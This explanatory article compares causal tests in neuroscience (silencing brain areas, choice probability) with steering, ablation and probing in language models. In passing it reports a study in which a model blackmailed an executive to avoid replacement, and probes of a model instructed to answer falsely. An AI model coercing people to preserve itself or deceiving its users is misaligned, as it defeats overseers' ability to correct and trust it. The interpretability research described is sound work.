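In a hypothetical model, Z is a fair coin. R lies between 0 and 1 when Z is 0, and between 1 and 2 when Z is 1. The model misbehaves if Z is 1 or if R is above 5. Without steering, R predicts misconduct perfectly, and if a researcher adds 6 to R, the model always misbehaves. In ordinary use R never exceeds 2, so Z causes all the misconduct, although both results suggest that R is responsible. The researcher could discover this by adding only 0.5 to R or by subtracting from it, since neither would change how often the model misbehaves.

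Subtracting the "desperate" vector lowered the blackmail rate from 22 per cent to zero. If desperation affected conduct only at artificially high levels, lowering it should have had no effect, so the result is important evidence that desperation also affects conduct at normal levels. The evidence isn't conclusive, because subtracting a fixed amount can push the projection below its normal range, just as adding can push it above.

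The same caution applies to MT. Without stimulation, a cell fires only slightly more before choices of its preferred direction. A current that excites a cluster of cells 200 times a second is a much larger and more coordinated change. Stimulation shows that the rest of the brain uses MT's output, but the small fluctuations that choice probability measures could still come partly or mostly from feedback.

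To find out how much of a correlation R accounts for, researchers need to compare the size of R's effect with the size of the observed relationship, as well as their signs. In the linear example from Weichwald and Peters, R's effect is 1, but an estimate from observation alone would be 3.5, so R accounts for about 29 per cent of the observed relationship. For a language model, a researcher could measure how much the projection normally varies, steer by small amounts within that range, and compare the resulting change in behaviour with the difference seen without steering. Close agreement would suggest that R accounts for most of the correlation.

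### Whether the direction deserves its name

A direction can control a behaviour without being the variable that its name suggests. Joshi and colleagues discuss a vector that reliably makes a model more polite or more likely to refuse. The experiment establishes only that the vector can control the behaviour, although researchers often conclude that the model has a "refusal variable" that normally determines whether it refuses. The vector may combine several concepts or exploit a shortcut that plays no part in the model's normal computation, and other vectors may work equally well. Raj likewise does not claim that the directions studied are the only internal representations of the behaviours.

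Joshi and colleagues suggest looking for evidence that the direction behaves like a single, reusable variable. Its effects should be specific, persist on new kinds of text, and combine sensibly with those of other interventions. For example, if a "desperate" vector represents desperation, it should affect behaviour in desperate situations that do not involve a deadline, and a vector for urgency alone should not produce the same results.

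The emotion vectors pass some of these tests, since they come from short stories but also affect behaviour in office emails and computer code. But their names can mislead. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors represent whichever emotion is most relevant to the text, whoever it belongs to. In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector was active when the model read the executive's pleas for secrecy, and again when the model reasoned about its own replacement. Because the researchers steered throughout the scenario, they may have changed how the model interpreted the executive's situation as well as its own.

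*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects to the stronger reading that the model has "functional emotions". In animals, an emotion reorganises attention, decision speed and motivation, but the paper argues that Claude's vectors alter its output without such a reorganisation. It adds that the vectors are more uniform than human emotions, whose neural signatures vary. Anthropic does not claim that the model feels anything, and uses "functional" to mean that the representations influence behaviour in ways modelled on human emotion. The steering results support that influence, but they cannot show whether "emotion" is the right word for its source, because a vector for "what a desperate character would do next" could produce the same blackmail rates.

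## Removing the activity: inactivation and ablation

Removing a response tests whether the behaviour depends on it in normal operation, whereas steering shows what the response can do when a researcher adds to it. In the previous section's hypothetical model, adding 6 to R always produced misconduct, but setting R to zero would leave the rate at its usual 50 per cent, because R does not affect misconduct in ordinary use.

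If removing the activity changes the behaviour, the behaviour normally depends on R in some way, though not necessarily in the way the correlation suggests. For example, silencing a visual area may impair an animal's judgement because the animal loses information about the stimulus, even if the choice probabilities of the area's cells come entirely from feedback.

### Methods of removal

Slonina, Poole and Bizley compare the main methods for brain tissue in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* (Slonina, Poole and Bizley, 2022):

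| Method | How it works | Time scale | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | Destroys the tissue | Permanent | The rest of the brain adapts |
| Drugs such as muscimol | Inhibit nearby cells | Minutes to days | The spread is hard to control |
| Cooling | Reduces firing | Minutes to an hour | Deep layers may stay active |
| Chemogenetics | A drug acts on receptors that researchers have added to the cells genetically | Minutes to hours | Some cells lack the receptor |
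| Optogenetics | Light acts on proteins added in the same way | Milliseconds | Light may not reach all the cells |

A small inactivation may miss part of the target, while a large one may silence neighbouring areas too.

In a language model, researchers can remove a direction from the activations h with the ablation formula given earlier, which is simpler for a direction d of length 1:

h′ = h − (h·d)d

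For example, if h = (2, 1) and d = (0.6, 0.8), the projection h·d is 2. Subtracting 2d gives h′ = (0.8, −0.6), whose projection onto d is zero. Anything perpendicular to d stays the same. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) applied this formula to an image model, using the direction from which a probe read depth as d. The study compared the resulting damage with the damage from removing ten random directions. It also removed d in steps of a tenth to see how the damage grew.

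After a direction is removed at one layer, a later layer can write it back into the activations. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) therefore projected out a direction at every layer, which made one model abandon correct answers under user pressure somewhat less often. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) reports that ablating a direction in a larger model more than halved the natural rate of a behaviour, while ablating a random direction had no effect.

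Researchers can also set a single unit to zero or to its average over many prompts. Neither value is necessarily neutral. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such interventions on one scale. They compare two prompts that differ only in whether a statement is true. If a unit has activation a on the current prompt and a′ on its partner, and the researcher sets it to v, the dose is

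λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

where m is halfway between a and a′. A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the unit its partner's value.

Suppose a unit's activation is 6 for true statements and 2 for false ones, with a neutral value of 4. Setting the unit to zero puts it 4 below neutral in both cases, which reverses and doubles the signal for true statements (a dose of −2) and doubles it without reversing it for false ones (a dose of +2). If three quarters of the prompts are false, the average activation is 3, and setting the unit to this average reverses and halves the signal for true statements (a dose of −0.5). Reporting only that the unit was "ablated" therefore omits how far the intervention moved it and in which direction.

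### The dispute over MT and LIP

The lateral intraparietal area (LIP) lies in the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain. When a monkey reports the direction of moving dots with an eye movement, many LIP cells gradually fire more if the evidence favours the target in their part of the visual field, and their firing rises faster when the motion is stronger. This made LIP a leading candidate for the place where the brain accumulates evidence.

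Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, tested this by recording from and silencing LIP and MT in two monkeys that judged the direction of motion. Mean choice probability was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP, so LIP predicted the choices much better. They then injected muscimol where they had found many typical cells, and confirmed with electrodes that the cells stopped firing.

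| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Mean choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Inactivation sessions | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity to motion | 68.5% | 3.7% (not significant) |

Moving the stimulus outside the part of the visual field affected by the MT injection restored performance, so the drug had not simply made the monkeys drowsy or inattentive. Silencing LIP had no statistically significant effect, and a rough calculation from the reported test puts the true effect between a 2 per cent gain in sensitivity and a 9 per cent loss. Even a 9 per cent loss would be far smaller than the loss caused by silencing MT.

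The LIP injections did affect another task, in which the monkeys remembered the positions of two targets and looked at whichever they liked. The monkeys chose the target on the side opposite the injection about 9 per cent less often, and their eye movements to that side were less accurate. Each half of the brain mainly represents the opposite side of the visual field. The drug therefore worked, but removing the activity did not measurably impair judgements of motion.

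Katz and colleagues considered whether other areas had compensated, but performance did not change within or between sessions in a way that would suggest this. To test whether the LIP in the other hemisphere had taken over, they ran six more sessions with both targets on the side of the visual field that the silenced LIP represents, and again found no clear deficit. They concluded that LIP's decision signals may be feedback or a by-product of long training, but did not rule out that LIP contributes alongside other areas that can support the decision without it.

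Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, suspected that the earlier injections had been too small. They mapped the LIP cells that stay active while a monkey plans an eye movement, and found them spread over 6 to 10 millimetres along the length of the area. They then silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue as Katz and colleagues had. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first. The researchers used muscimol in three of the monkeys and chemogenetic inactivation in the fourth.

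In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four monkeys chose the target on the side opposite the silenced LIP less often than before. In sessions with a clear initial bias, they chose correctly on only about 60 per cent of trials when that target was the right answer, compared with 80 to 100 per cent when the other target was. The bias gradually faded and had almost gone by trial 500. It was also weaker in later sessions for the three monkeys that received muscimol. The cells stayed silent throughout each session, so other cells must have compensated. Two monkeys still preferred treats on the unaffected side at the end of the experiment, which suggests they had adapted to the task rather than recovered in general.

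As Jeurissen and colleagues put it, "causation does not imply necessity". Averaging over a whole session would have hidden much of the effect they found, but Katz and colleagues did look for changes over time, so averaging alone does not explain their null result. Jeurissen and colleagues suggest that the smaller injections left enough LIP cells active to compensate immediately. They also note that the moving elements in the earlier task were very conspicuous, which may have reduced the need to add up evidence over time.

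The newer results show that LIP can influence these choices, but not that it accumulates the evidence. Silencing mainly made the monkeys favour one side, and its effect on their sensitivity to the evidence was inconsistent. Jeurissen and colleagues expected this, because LIP in the other hemisphere also carries evidence for both answers. But silencing would also cause a bias if LIP helped select targets without weighing evidence about motion.

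Studies of free choice make this alternative plausible. Christopoulos, Kagan and Andersen (2018), in *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions*, offered two monkeys a choice between equally rewarded targets, so the monkeys had nothing to judge. LIP inactivation reduced choices of the opposite side by 23 to 36 per cent when the monkeys chose with their eyes, but by only 11 to 12 per cent when they chose with a hand. Eye movements to a single instructed target remained accurate. LIP's importance thus depends on whether the animal has to choose and how it responds.

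### Widespread activity in the mouse brain

Activity in a brain area can predict a behaviour even when silencing that area has little effect on the behaviour. *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex* (Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2021) mapped this mismatch across the whole upper surface of the mouse cortex. Mice turned a wheel to bring whichever of two images had the higher contrast to the centre of the surrounding screens, or held the wheel still if no image appeared.

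Among trials with the same images, activity in most of the imaged regions predicted whether a mouse was about to move. This signal appeared up to 100 milliseconds before the movement and was strongest in the primary motor and somatosensory areas, which are involved in movement and touch. Only the visual cortex and a frontal area, the secondary motor cortex, carried information about the images.

The researchers silenced each site by shining a blue laser on it in mice whose inhibitory cells had been made sensitive to light. They tested 52 sites, each on about 1.4 per cent of trials. Silencing visual cortex reduced choices of the image on the opposite side by 35 per cent, and silencing the frontal area reduced them by 22 per cent. Silencing the primary motor or somatosensory area did not change how often the mice moved, even at nearly three times the laser power. But silencing the motor area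 lowered the peak speed of the wheel by 21 per cent, so its activity may help to carry out a movement without determining whether the mouse makes one.

The timing of the effects matched the timing of the information. In a separate experiment with 25-millisecond laser pulses, visual cortex was needed until about 130 milliseconds after the image appeared, and the frontal area until about 174. The mice typically moved after 273 milliseconds. These end points are more informative than the start points because each pulse suppresses activity for more than 100 milliseconds, so a pulse before the image can still affect the response to it.

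Zatka-Haas and colleagues then asked whether ordinary recordings could predict the effects of silencing. They fitted a model that predicted the mouse's choice from activity in the visual and frontal areas on both sides of the brain, without using any silencing data. In the fitted model, activity in visual cortex on one side favoured one choice and counted against the other, while frontal activity favoured both choices to different degrees. The model therefore predicted more turns in the wrong direction when visual activity was set to zero, but not when frontal activity was. A new silencing experiment gave similar results. This is better evidence for the model than a good fit to the original choices, because a model with the wrong causal structure might also fit those choices well.

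Each site was silenced rarely and at random, so the mice had little chance to learn a new strategy, but other regions could still have compensated within a trial. The signal before movement was also so widespread that silencing one site at a time may have left enough of it elsewhere. Zatka-Haas and colleagues say that ruling this out would require silencing several regions together.

### Splitting one correlation into parts

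Most inactivation studies test whether the animal's performance gets worse. In the study described earlier, Hou and colleagues also measured choice probability after silencing the cells at the recording site. They could do this because they used field potentials, which partly reflect a site's input, and that input continues after the site's own cells stop firing.

Two monkeys judged the direction of dots that appeared for 67 milliseconds while the researchers recorded from MT. Two others saw a noisy circular or radial pattern for 200 milliseconds and chose the matching pattern from a pair while the researchers recorded from V4. Muscimol stopped all detectable firing at the electrodes and reduced the power of stimulus-evoked field potentials by an average of 76 per cent.

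The drug also made the tasks harder for the monkeys, which could by itself alter choice probability. Hou and colleagues therefore used stronger stimuli after the injection, such as dots with 8 to 16 per cent moving together in place of 4 to 8 per cent, so that the monkeys were right about equally often. They also included some trials without any signal in both conditions. These are the mean choice probabilities between 50 and 250 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared:

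| Frequency band | Area | Before muscimol | After muscimol |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-gamma (70–150 cycles per second) | MT | 0.509 | 0.499 |
| | V4 | 0.532 | 0.503 |
| | Both | 0.521 | 0.501 |
| Low-gamma (30–70 cycles per second) | MT | 0.517 | 0.518 |
| | V4 | 0.535 | 0.524 |
| | Both | 0.526 | 0.521 |

Silenced cells cannot influence the choice, so the low-gamma signal that remained must have come from feedback or a common cause. The signal dropped only slightly after the injection, well within the noise, so if causal and non-causal contributions add together, it was at least mostly non-causal from the start.

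Hou and colleagues partly addressed the possibility that muscimol removed the high-gamma signal whether or not the signal had a causal role. They trained a classifier to identify the stimulus from high-gamma activity, and in V4 its accuracy was almost the same before and after the injection (63 and 62 per cent). High-gamma activity there still carried some information about the stimulus, even though its link with the choice had disappeared. This argument is weak for MT, where accuracy fell from 57 to 52 per cent, close to chance. The fall was not statistically significant, but high-gamma activity in MT carried little information about the stimulus even before the injection.

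Alpha-beta fluctuations, at 5 to 30 cycles per second, had no consistent relationship with the choice across the four monkeys, partly because of the outcome of the previous trial. After muscimol, choice probability in the 300 milliseconds before the stimulus was higher in every monkey following an unrewarded trial (0.52 to 0.53) than following a rewarded one (0.47 to 0.52). These signals came before the stimulus, so they could not have been a response to it. A missed reward may have changed the monkey's attention or arousal, which then affected both the field potentials and the choice, but an indirect test did not support arousal as the link.

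All these effects are small. By the approximate formula given earlier, a choice probability of 0.521 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.05 between the signal and the decision variable, so they share about 0.2 per cent of their variance. The comparison rests on only 14 pairs of sessions, five from one monkey and three from each of the others. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between monkeys, there was only marginal evidence that the drug's effect on high-gamma choice probability depended on the period of the trial (p = 0.049). The model was fitted to each band separately, so it did not directly test whether the drug affected high-gamma more than low-gamma.

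The inference from persistence also depends on assumptions about the source of the signal. Muscimol typically spreads less than 2 millimetres, so the rest of MT or V4 could still influence the choice. If low-gamma activity at the silenced site reflected noise shared with those cells or with another visual area, the signal at the electrode would not affect the choice even though a related signal elsewhere did. Hou and colleagues accept that shared noise, as well as feedback, is a possible source. The drug might also have changed the source. If the monkeys relied more on other areas after the injection, input from those areas might have predicted their choices better than before, and the similar values before and after would be a coincidence.

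Timing would not have revealed these different sources, because the latencies of the choice signals before the injection did not differ reliably between frequency bands (about 101 milliseconds in high-gamma, 110 in low-gamma and 116 in alpha-beta).

### What a null result can mean

When behaviour survives the removal of a response, the response may have no role, but there are several other explanations. Each calls for a different follow-up:

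| Explanation | Follow-up | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| A second route does the same job | Remove both routes together | More damage than the separate effects added up |
| Other areas compensate through learning | Test the first trials, or silence briefly on random trials | An early deficit that later fades |
| Later layers restore the signal | Remove it at every layer, or hold later components at their normal values | A deficit appears |
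| The removal was incomplete | Record to check for remaining activity, and silence a larger region | The deficit grows |

If none of these produces a deficit, the case for no role in that task becomes much stronger.

Slonina and colleagues describe a study that used cooling to silence the primary auditory cortex and a neighbouring area called the dorsal zone. Silencing both caused a deficit in locating sounds as large as the one researchers often attribute to the primary area, but silencing either alone did not. Earlier studies had probably silenced part of the dorsal zone by accident and attributed the whole deficit to the primary area.

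Animals may also solve a task in a simpler way than the experimenter intended. Removing auditory cortex severely impairs the ability to tell rising from falling tones if both sweep through the same frequencies. The deficit is only mild if their frequency ranges partly differ, because the animal can then listen for the first or last pitch. Rewarding correct answers on trials when a brain area is silenced can make the problem worse, because the animal learns which alternative strategies work.

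### Self-repair in language models

A language model's weights do not change while it runs, so it cannot learn to compensate as a monkey can. But when a researcher removes one component, later ones can compensate immediately by responding differently. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported this for ablated attention layers, even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so might teach it to cope with damage. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it in several model families when they removed single attention heads, which work in parallel within an attention layer. The repair varied greatly between prompts and was usually incomplete, though it sometimes more than made up for the loss.

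The best-known example of compensation after ablation comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads help to write this name into the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

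Ablating one component at a time can miss a backup. Suppose a model succeeds if either head P or head Q works, and head N does nothing. Removing only Q or only N has no effect. Once P is gone, removing Q makes the model fail, while removing N still changes nothing. Gong and colleagues proved that, in the intact model, a dormant backup head and an irrelevant one can match even in their activations and in how sensitive the output is to them.

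Their method therefore measures how much the effect of removing each head grows once the primary heads are removed. It separated the eight known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they first removed a different trio of heads that did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the backups were responding to the loss of those particular heads rather than to damage in general. They also removed the primary heads while holding the detected backups at their normal outputs. The model's preference for the right name dropped sharply, which shows that the change in the backups caused much of the repair.

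Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of what looks like a backup switching on is a later component ceasing to counteract the one that was removed. Suppose that one component adds 10 to the score for the right answer and a later component responds by subtracting 3, for a total of 7. If a researcher removes the first component, the second stops subtracting, so the score falls by 7 instead of 10. This smaller drop makes it look as though the second component has repaired 3 units of damage.

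The two explanations predict different responses to partial removal. A component that switches on when the signal is lost should stay the same up to some threshold and then change. A counterweight should change in proportion to the dose. Ahmad and colleagues measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to true-or-false judgements while they varied the dose to a main component, and described the result with a straight line:

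contribution = baseline + γλ

A negative slope γ indicates a counterweight. Across four models, 68 of the 81 components had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 well. The researchers had chosen components linked to words for truth and falsehood, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere.

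The same idea accounts for part of the GPT-2 example. Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights. But dormant backups may exist too. In another model, Pythia-410M, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information, one after another. Heads that suppress copied words gradually stopped doing so, as counterweights would, while the net response of the backup heads grew.

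The distinction affects how researchers should read an ablation. In the counterweight example, the first component's correct total effect in normal operation is 7, and 10 is only its direct contribution. With a dormant backup, the small change after ablation correctly shows that the model can do without the component, but greatly understates how much the component normally contributes.

### Two areas with shared noise

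Noise shared with another area can also explain why an area has strong choice signals but no apparent effect when silenced. As described earlier, cells in VIP predict a monkey's judgements of its own heading better than cells in MSTd do, but only inactivating MSTd impairs those judgements. Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018) showed in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* that two opposite decoding schemes could explain this.

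In both, each area provides an estimate of the heading, and the brain takes a weighted average of the two:

estimate = a_M × (MSTd estimate) + a_V × (VIP estimate), where a_M + a_V = 1

The animal's precision depends on the variance of this average. In the model, when an experimenter silences one area, the brain relies entirely on the other.

In the first scheme, VIP has almost no weight. The fitted variances were 5 for the MSTd estimate and 38 for the VIP estimate, with a covariance of 10. If we treat VIP's weight as zero, the decision depends only on the MSTd estimate. Because the covariance is twice the variance of the MSTd estimate, whenever noise shifts that estimate by one degree, the VIP estimate shifts by two degrees on average. Cells in the two areas were about equally sensitive to heading, so VIP cells would correlate with the choice about twice as strongly as MSTd cells, despite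 not contributing to it. Silencing VIP would then change nothing, while silencing MSTd would leave only the much noisier VIP estimate to guide the decision.

In the second scheme, VIP has more weight than MSTd. The fitted variances were 15 for MSTd and 45 for VIP, with no covariance, and the weights were about 0.44 and 0.56. The variance of the average is then

0.44² × 15 + 0.56² × 45 ≈ 17

Without VIP, the variance is 15, so performance hardly changes even though VIP had supplied more than half of the estimate. Without MSTd, the variance is 45, and performance is clearly worse. Silencing VIP appears harmless because the brain had given its noisy signal too much weight, so the benefit of removing the noise roughly offsets the loss of information.

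The second scheme is fragile, because if the two areas shared even weak noise, silencing VIP should improve the monkey's performance, and experimenters did not observe this. It also requires the brain to waste most of the information in both areas. Researchers could distinguish the schemes without measuring the shared noise by silencing VIP and recording from MSTd. Under the second scheme, the correlation between MSTd cells and the choice should roughly double, because MSTd would now determine the whole estimate. Under the first, the correlation should barely change, because MSTd already determined nearly all of the estimate before VIP was silenced.

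## Information that can be read out but is not used

In the first of those two schemes, VIP predicts the monkey's choice but contributes nothing to it. Similar cases occur in neural networks, where they are easier to study. A probe can read a property from a layer almost perfectly even though no later step uses that property to produce the behaviour. Such information is a *by-product*. In a causal graph, the input has separate routes to the by-product and to the behaviour, and no arrow runs from the by-product to the behaviour.

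Whether information counts as a by-product depends on the behaviour. A model may need the information that a noun is plural to predict the next verb, but not to predict an adverb after that verb.

### Why an accurate probe is not enough

A probe learns from a layer's activations and a set of labels, such as whether each prompt is in French. Later layers do not affect its training. If a researcher replaced the weights of those later layers with random numbers, the model would produce nonsense, but the probe's accuracy would not change.

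Suppose the later layers compute a score for the answer "yes" by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the results. If w is the vector of weights, adding α times a probe direction p to the activations changes the score by α(w·p), which is zero when p is perpendicular to w. A layer with thousands of activations has many directions that are nearly perpendicular to w, and a probe can read the property from any of them that carries information about it.

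A probe's accuracy also depends on the signal's size relative to the noise, not its absolute size. If a property shifts a projection by 0.01 and everything else shifts it by 0.001, a probe will separate the cases almost perfectly, but a later layer that responds to shifts of about 1 would hardly change its output.

Ravichander and colleagues found that models encode linguistic properties even when the task can be solved without them. Hewitt and Liang showed that a probe can sometimes beat chance on linguistically meaningless labels. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) cites both results.

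### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues were the first to test systematically whether a model uses the information a probe can read. They studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe to read a grammatical property, projected out the directions it used, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until no probe was appreciably more accurate than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

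A probe identified with 85 per cent accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59 per cent for always guessing the most common answer. When this information was removed from the final layer, word prediction accuracy stayed at 94 per cent. Detailed parts of speech could be read out with similar accuracy (90 per cent), but removing them cut word prediction accuracy to 12 per cent, while removing the same number of random directions cut it to 56 per cent. Across all six properties in the study, probe accuracy had no detectable relationship with how much removal harmed word prediction, though six is a small number for such a test.

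The result for phrases applies to the last layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not in the last one.

Later researchers have mostly kept the design but changed how they remove information. To erase detailed parts of speech, the original procedure had to delete 585 of the layer's 768 directions, which inevitably destroys other information. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three properties and found that for two of them, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property. The original conclusion about parts of speech still held when they used a method that needs only one direction per category. Word prediction accuracy fell from 94 to 65 per cent when they removed parts of speech, but barely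 changed when they removed random directions.

### A task with a known solution

Researchers can more easily judge whether a model uses a property when they know what the task requires. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small two-layer models on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, a model needs to know the type of the most recent unclosed bracket, but not the depth, the number of unclosed brackets.

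On harder versions of the task, a probe's estimates of depth still correlated with the true depth at about 0.67, but removing the directions the probe used had no effect on accuracy. The researchers then blocked attention from each closing position to the one opening bracket that mattered. Accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random connection.

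Even here, "unused" may be too strong. Further tests of how the model computes its attention showed that the directions for depth and for distance between brackets had some effect on where the model attended, although the original ablation had suggested that they did nothing.

### Readable from the start of training

If a model learns to represent a property before it learns to use it, probes should succeed early in training and interventions only later. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, looked for this pattern in Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies saved throughout training. Xun tested six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, with eight copies of each saved between training steps 1,000 and 143,000. The tasks were simple contrasts between answers, some with distracting cues or a misleading prior expectation.

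By step 1,000, a probe could already read the relevant variable in every model with an AUROC of at least 0.99. The models' own preference for the right answer lagged far behind. In the 12-billion-parameter model, its AUROC was 0.52 early on, about chance, and reached 0.91 only at the end.

Xun then steered with the direction that the probe had found and measured the change in the score for the right answer relative to its strongest rival. Random directions of the same length, added at the same place, gave a baseline:

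z = (effect of the probe direction − average effect of random directions) / standard deviation of the random effects

In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, z was between −2 and 2, so steering had no distinguishable effect. In four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, steering towards the right answer made it less likely. Steering helped only in the largest model at step 8,000. If the z-scores follow a bell curve, about two of the 48 would fall outside that range by chance, and this success may be one of them.

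The null results at later checkpoints are more informative than the early ones, because a model that cannot yet do the task is unlikely to use the variable. At the end of training, the projection onto the probe direction in the largest model was typically 2.16 in size. Adding 1 to this projection changed the answer score by about 0.002, whereas a random edit of the same length typically changed the score by about 0.03.

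Xun acknowledges that adding a direction at one site is a weak form of steering. Xun argues, however, that pushing along the direction a probe reads is the simplest test of whether that direction also controls the output, and adds that stronger pushes had no more effect. This is a fair test of the direction, but it leaves open whether the models use the same information at other sites or in another form. Raj chose the layer and strength of steering by their effect on behaviour and succeeded far more often, so Xun's results do not carry over to steering in general. Repeating Xun's experiment on two models from another family, OLMo-2, gave similar results, but the effects were weaker.

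### The realization effect

People tend to take more risks after a loss on paper, such as a fall in the price of shares they still hold, than after a loss they have realized by selling. Economists call this the *realization effect*. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) asked whether language models do the same, and whether an internal representation of the difference between paper and realized losses influences their choices.

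One study used pairs of prompts that differed in whether a gain or loss was still open or already settled. In Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, it computed a direction from the difference in average layer 18 activations between the two versions, over 756 pairs. In another 756 pairs, the settled version had the higher projection onto this direction 91 per cent of the time. In 324 pairs that asked the model to make a bet or an investment, the figure was 81 per cent.

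At first, the projection also seemed to predict the bets, which were 84 Swiss francs larger, on a scale from 1 to 1,000, when the projection was one standard deviation higher. But the prompts also differed in their subject, the amount of money and whether it was a gain or a loss. When Walsh and Barkett adjusted for these, the difference shrank to 5 francs and was no longer statistically significant. Within matched pairs, the difference in projection was almost uncorrelated with the difference in bets (a correlation of 0.07). We would expect this pattern if common causes in the prompts produced the original correlation.

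Steering showed no sign of a causal effect either. Steering towards "settled" raised the average bet by 7 to 15 francs, depending on the strength, but steering towards "open" also raised it, by 12 francs. The median change was zero at every strength.

The experiment steered only at the last token of the prompt and in one layer. Later layers could still get the original information from earlier tokens through attention, so the model may have used it that way. However, there was little behaviour for the direction to explain. In a larger experiment that pooled 25 models, realized losses led to bigger bets, the opposite of the human pattern. When Walsh and Barkett asked Gemma directly whether a gain or loss was realized, it was right only 52 per cent of the time, although a flaw in the prompts makes this figure unreliable. The model may therefore be unable to report a property that a probe reads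 well.

### A direction can matter when its closest components do not

A direction that has a causal effect can also be partly made up of by-products. *Decodability is Not Causality* used a sparse autoencoder to break a probe's truth direction into simpler patterns. The model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, was instructed to give wrong answers when judging whether factual statements were true or false. The probe distinguished true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

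*Decodability is Not Causality* compared the effect of removing the whole direction with the effect of removing sets of 16 patterns:

| What the researchers removed | Share of answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% |
| 16 patterns important to both the probe and the output | 12.1% |
| The 16 patterns most closely aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random patterns | 0.7% |

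The probe's direction therefore did affect the answers, but the patterns closest to it were mostly the wrong ones for explaining how. Those patterns shifted the probe's reading about three times as much as the shared patterns did, while changing only about half as many answers.

Removing the closest patterns had a weaker effect on the answers than removing the shared ones, even though it was a larger intervention. On average, it took away 13.9 per cent of the length of the activation vector, compared with 5.7 per cent for the shared patterns. One problem is that alignment does not measure how active a pattern is. When the researchers chose 16 patterns by their contribution to the probe's output, which combines alignment with activity, removing them changed 17.6 per cent of answers. So the probe did contain useful information about which patterns mattered, but its weights alone were not enough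 to identify them.

The changes also did not make the model more honest. Among 800 answers, removing the shared patterns turned 86 from "true" to "false" and only 4 from "false" to "true", and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent. The patterns controlled the model's tendency to answer "true" rather than whether it deceives.

### Detecting, steering and silencing

Researchers want to use a direction to *detect* a behaviour in new text, to *steer* the model towards or away from it, and to *silence* the behaviour by projecting the direction out. A small single-author study, posted in April 2026, tested all three uses on refusal and sycophancy. It found directions both by taking a difference of averages and by training a logistic-regression probe.

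The author reports that every direction could steer, with stronger steering reducing the behaviour more. The directions differed in whether they could silence it:

| Model and behaviour | Difference of averages | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Silences | Silences |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Fails (refusals rise by 3 percentage points) | Silences |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Silences | Fails |
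| Mistral-7B, refusal | Fails | Fails at three of four checkpoints |

The paper also reports that detection succeeded throughout, with an AUROC of at least 0.91. But it lists an AUROC of 0.49, which is chance level, for Mistral's difference of averages, so that direction seems to have failed at detection too. Gemma-2 and the Llama-3 result for sycophancy are clearer examples of a direction that can be used to detect and steer behaviour but not to silence it.

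A confound such as formality, in the earlier example, can produce this combination. Let v be a harm direction that makes the model refuse and u the direction for formality, again perpendicular and of length 1. If the refused prompts used to find the direction are on average 1 unit more harmful than the others, but also 3 units more formal, the difference of averages, scaled to length 1, is

d = (v + 3u) / √10 ≈ 0.32v + 0.95u

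This direction detects refusals well as long as harmful prompts remain more formal than harmless ones. Adding 10d also steers the model towards refusal, because it raises harm by 3.2 units, even though it raises formality by 9.5. But if a new prompt has 1 unit of harm and neutral formality, its projection onto d is 0.32. Subtracting 0.32d removes only 0.32 × 0.32, or about 0.1, from its harm component, so the model keeps about 90 per cent of the signal that makes it refuse.

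Silencing would seem more effective on prompts with the original mix of harm and formality. A prompt with 1 unit of harm and 3 of formality lies exactly along d, so the projection removes both. Researchers therefore need to test silencing on prompts where the suspected confound does not accompany the behaviour.

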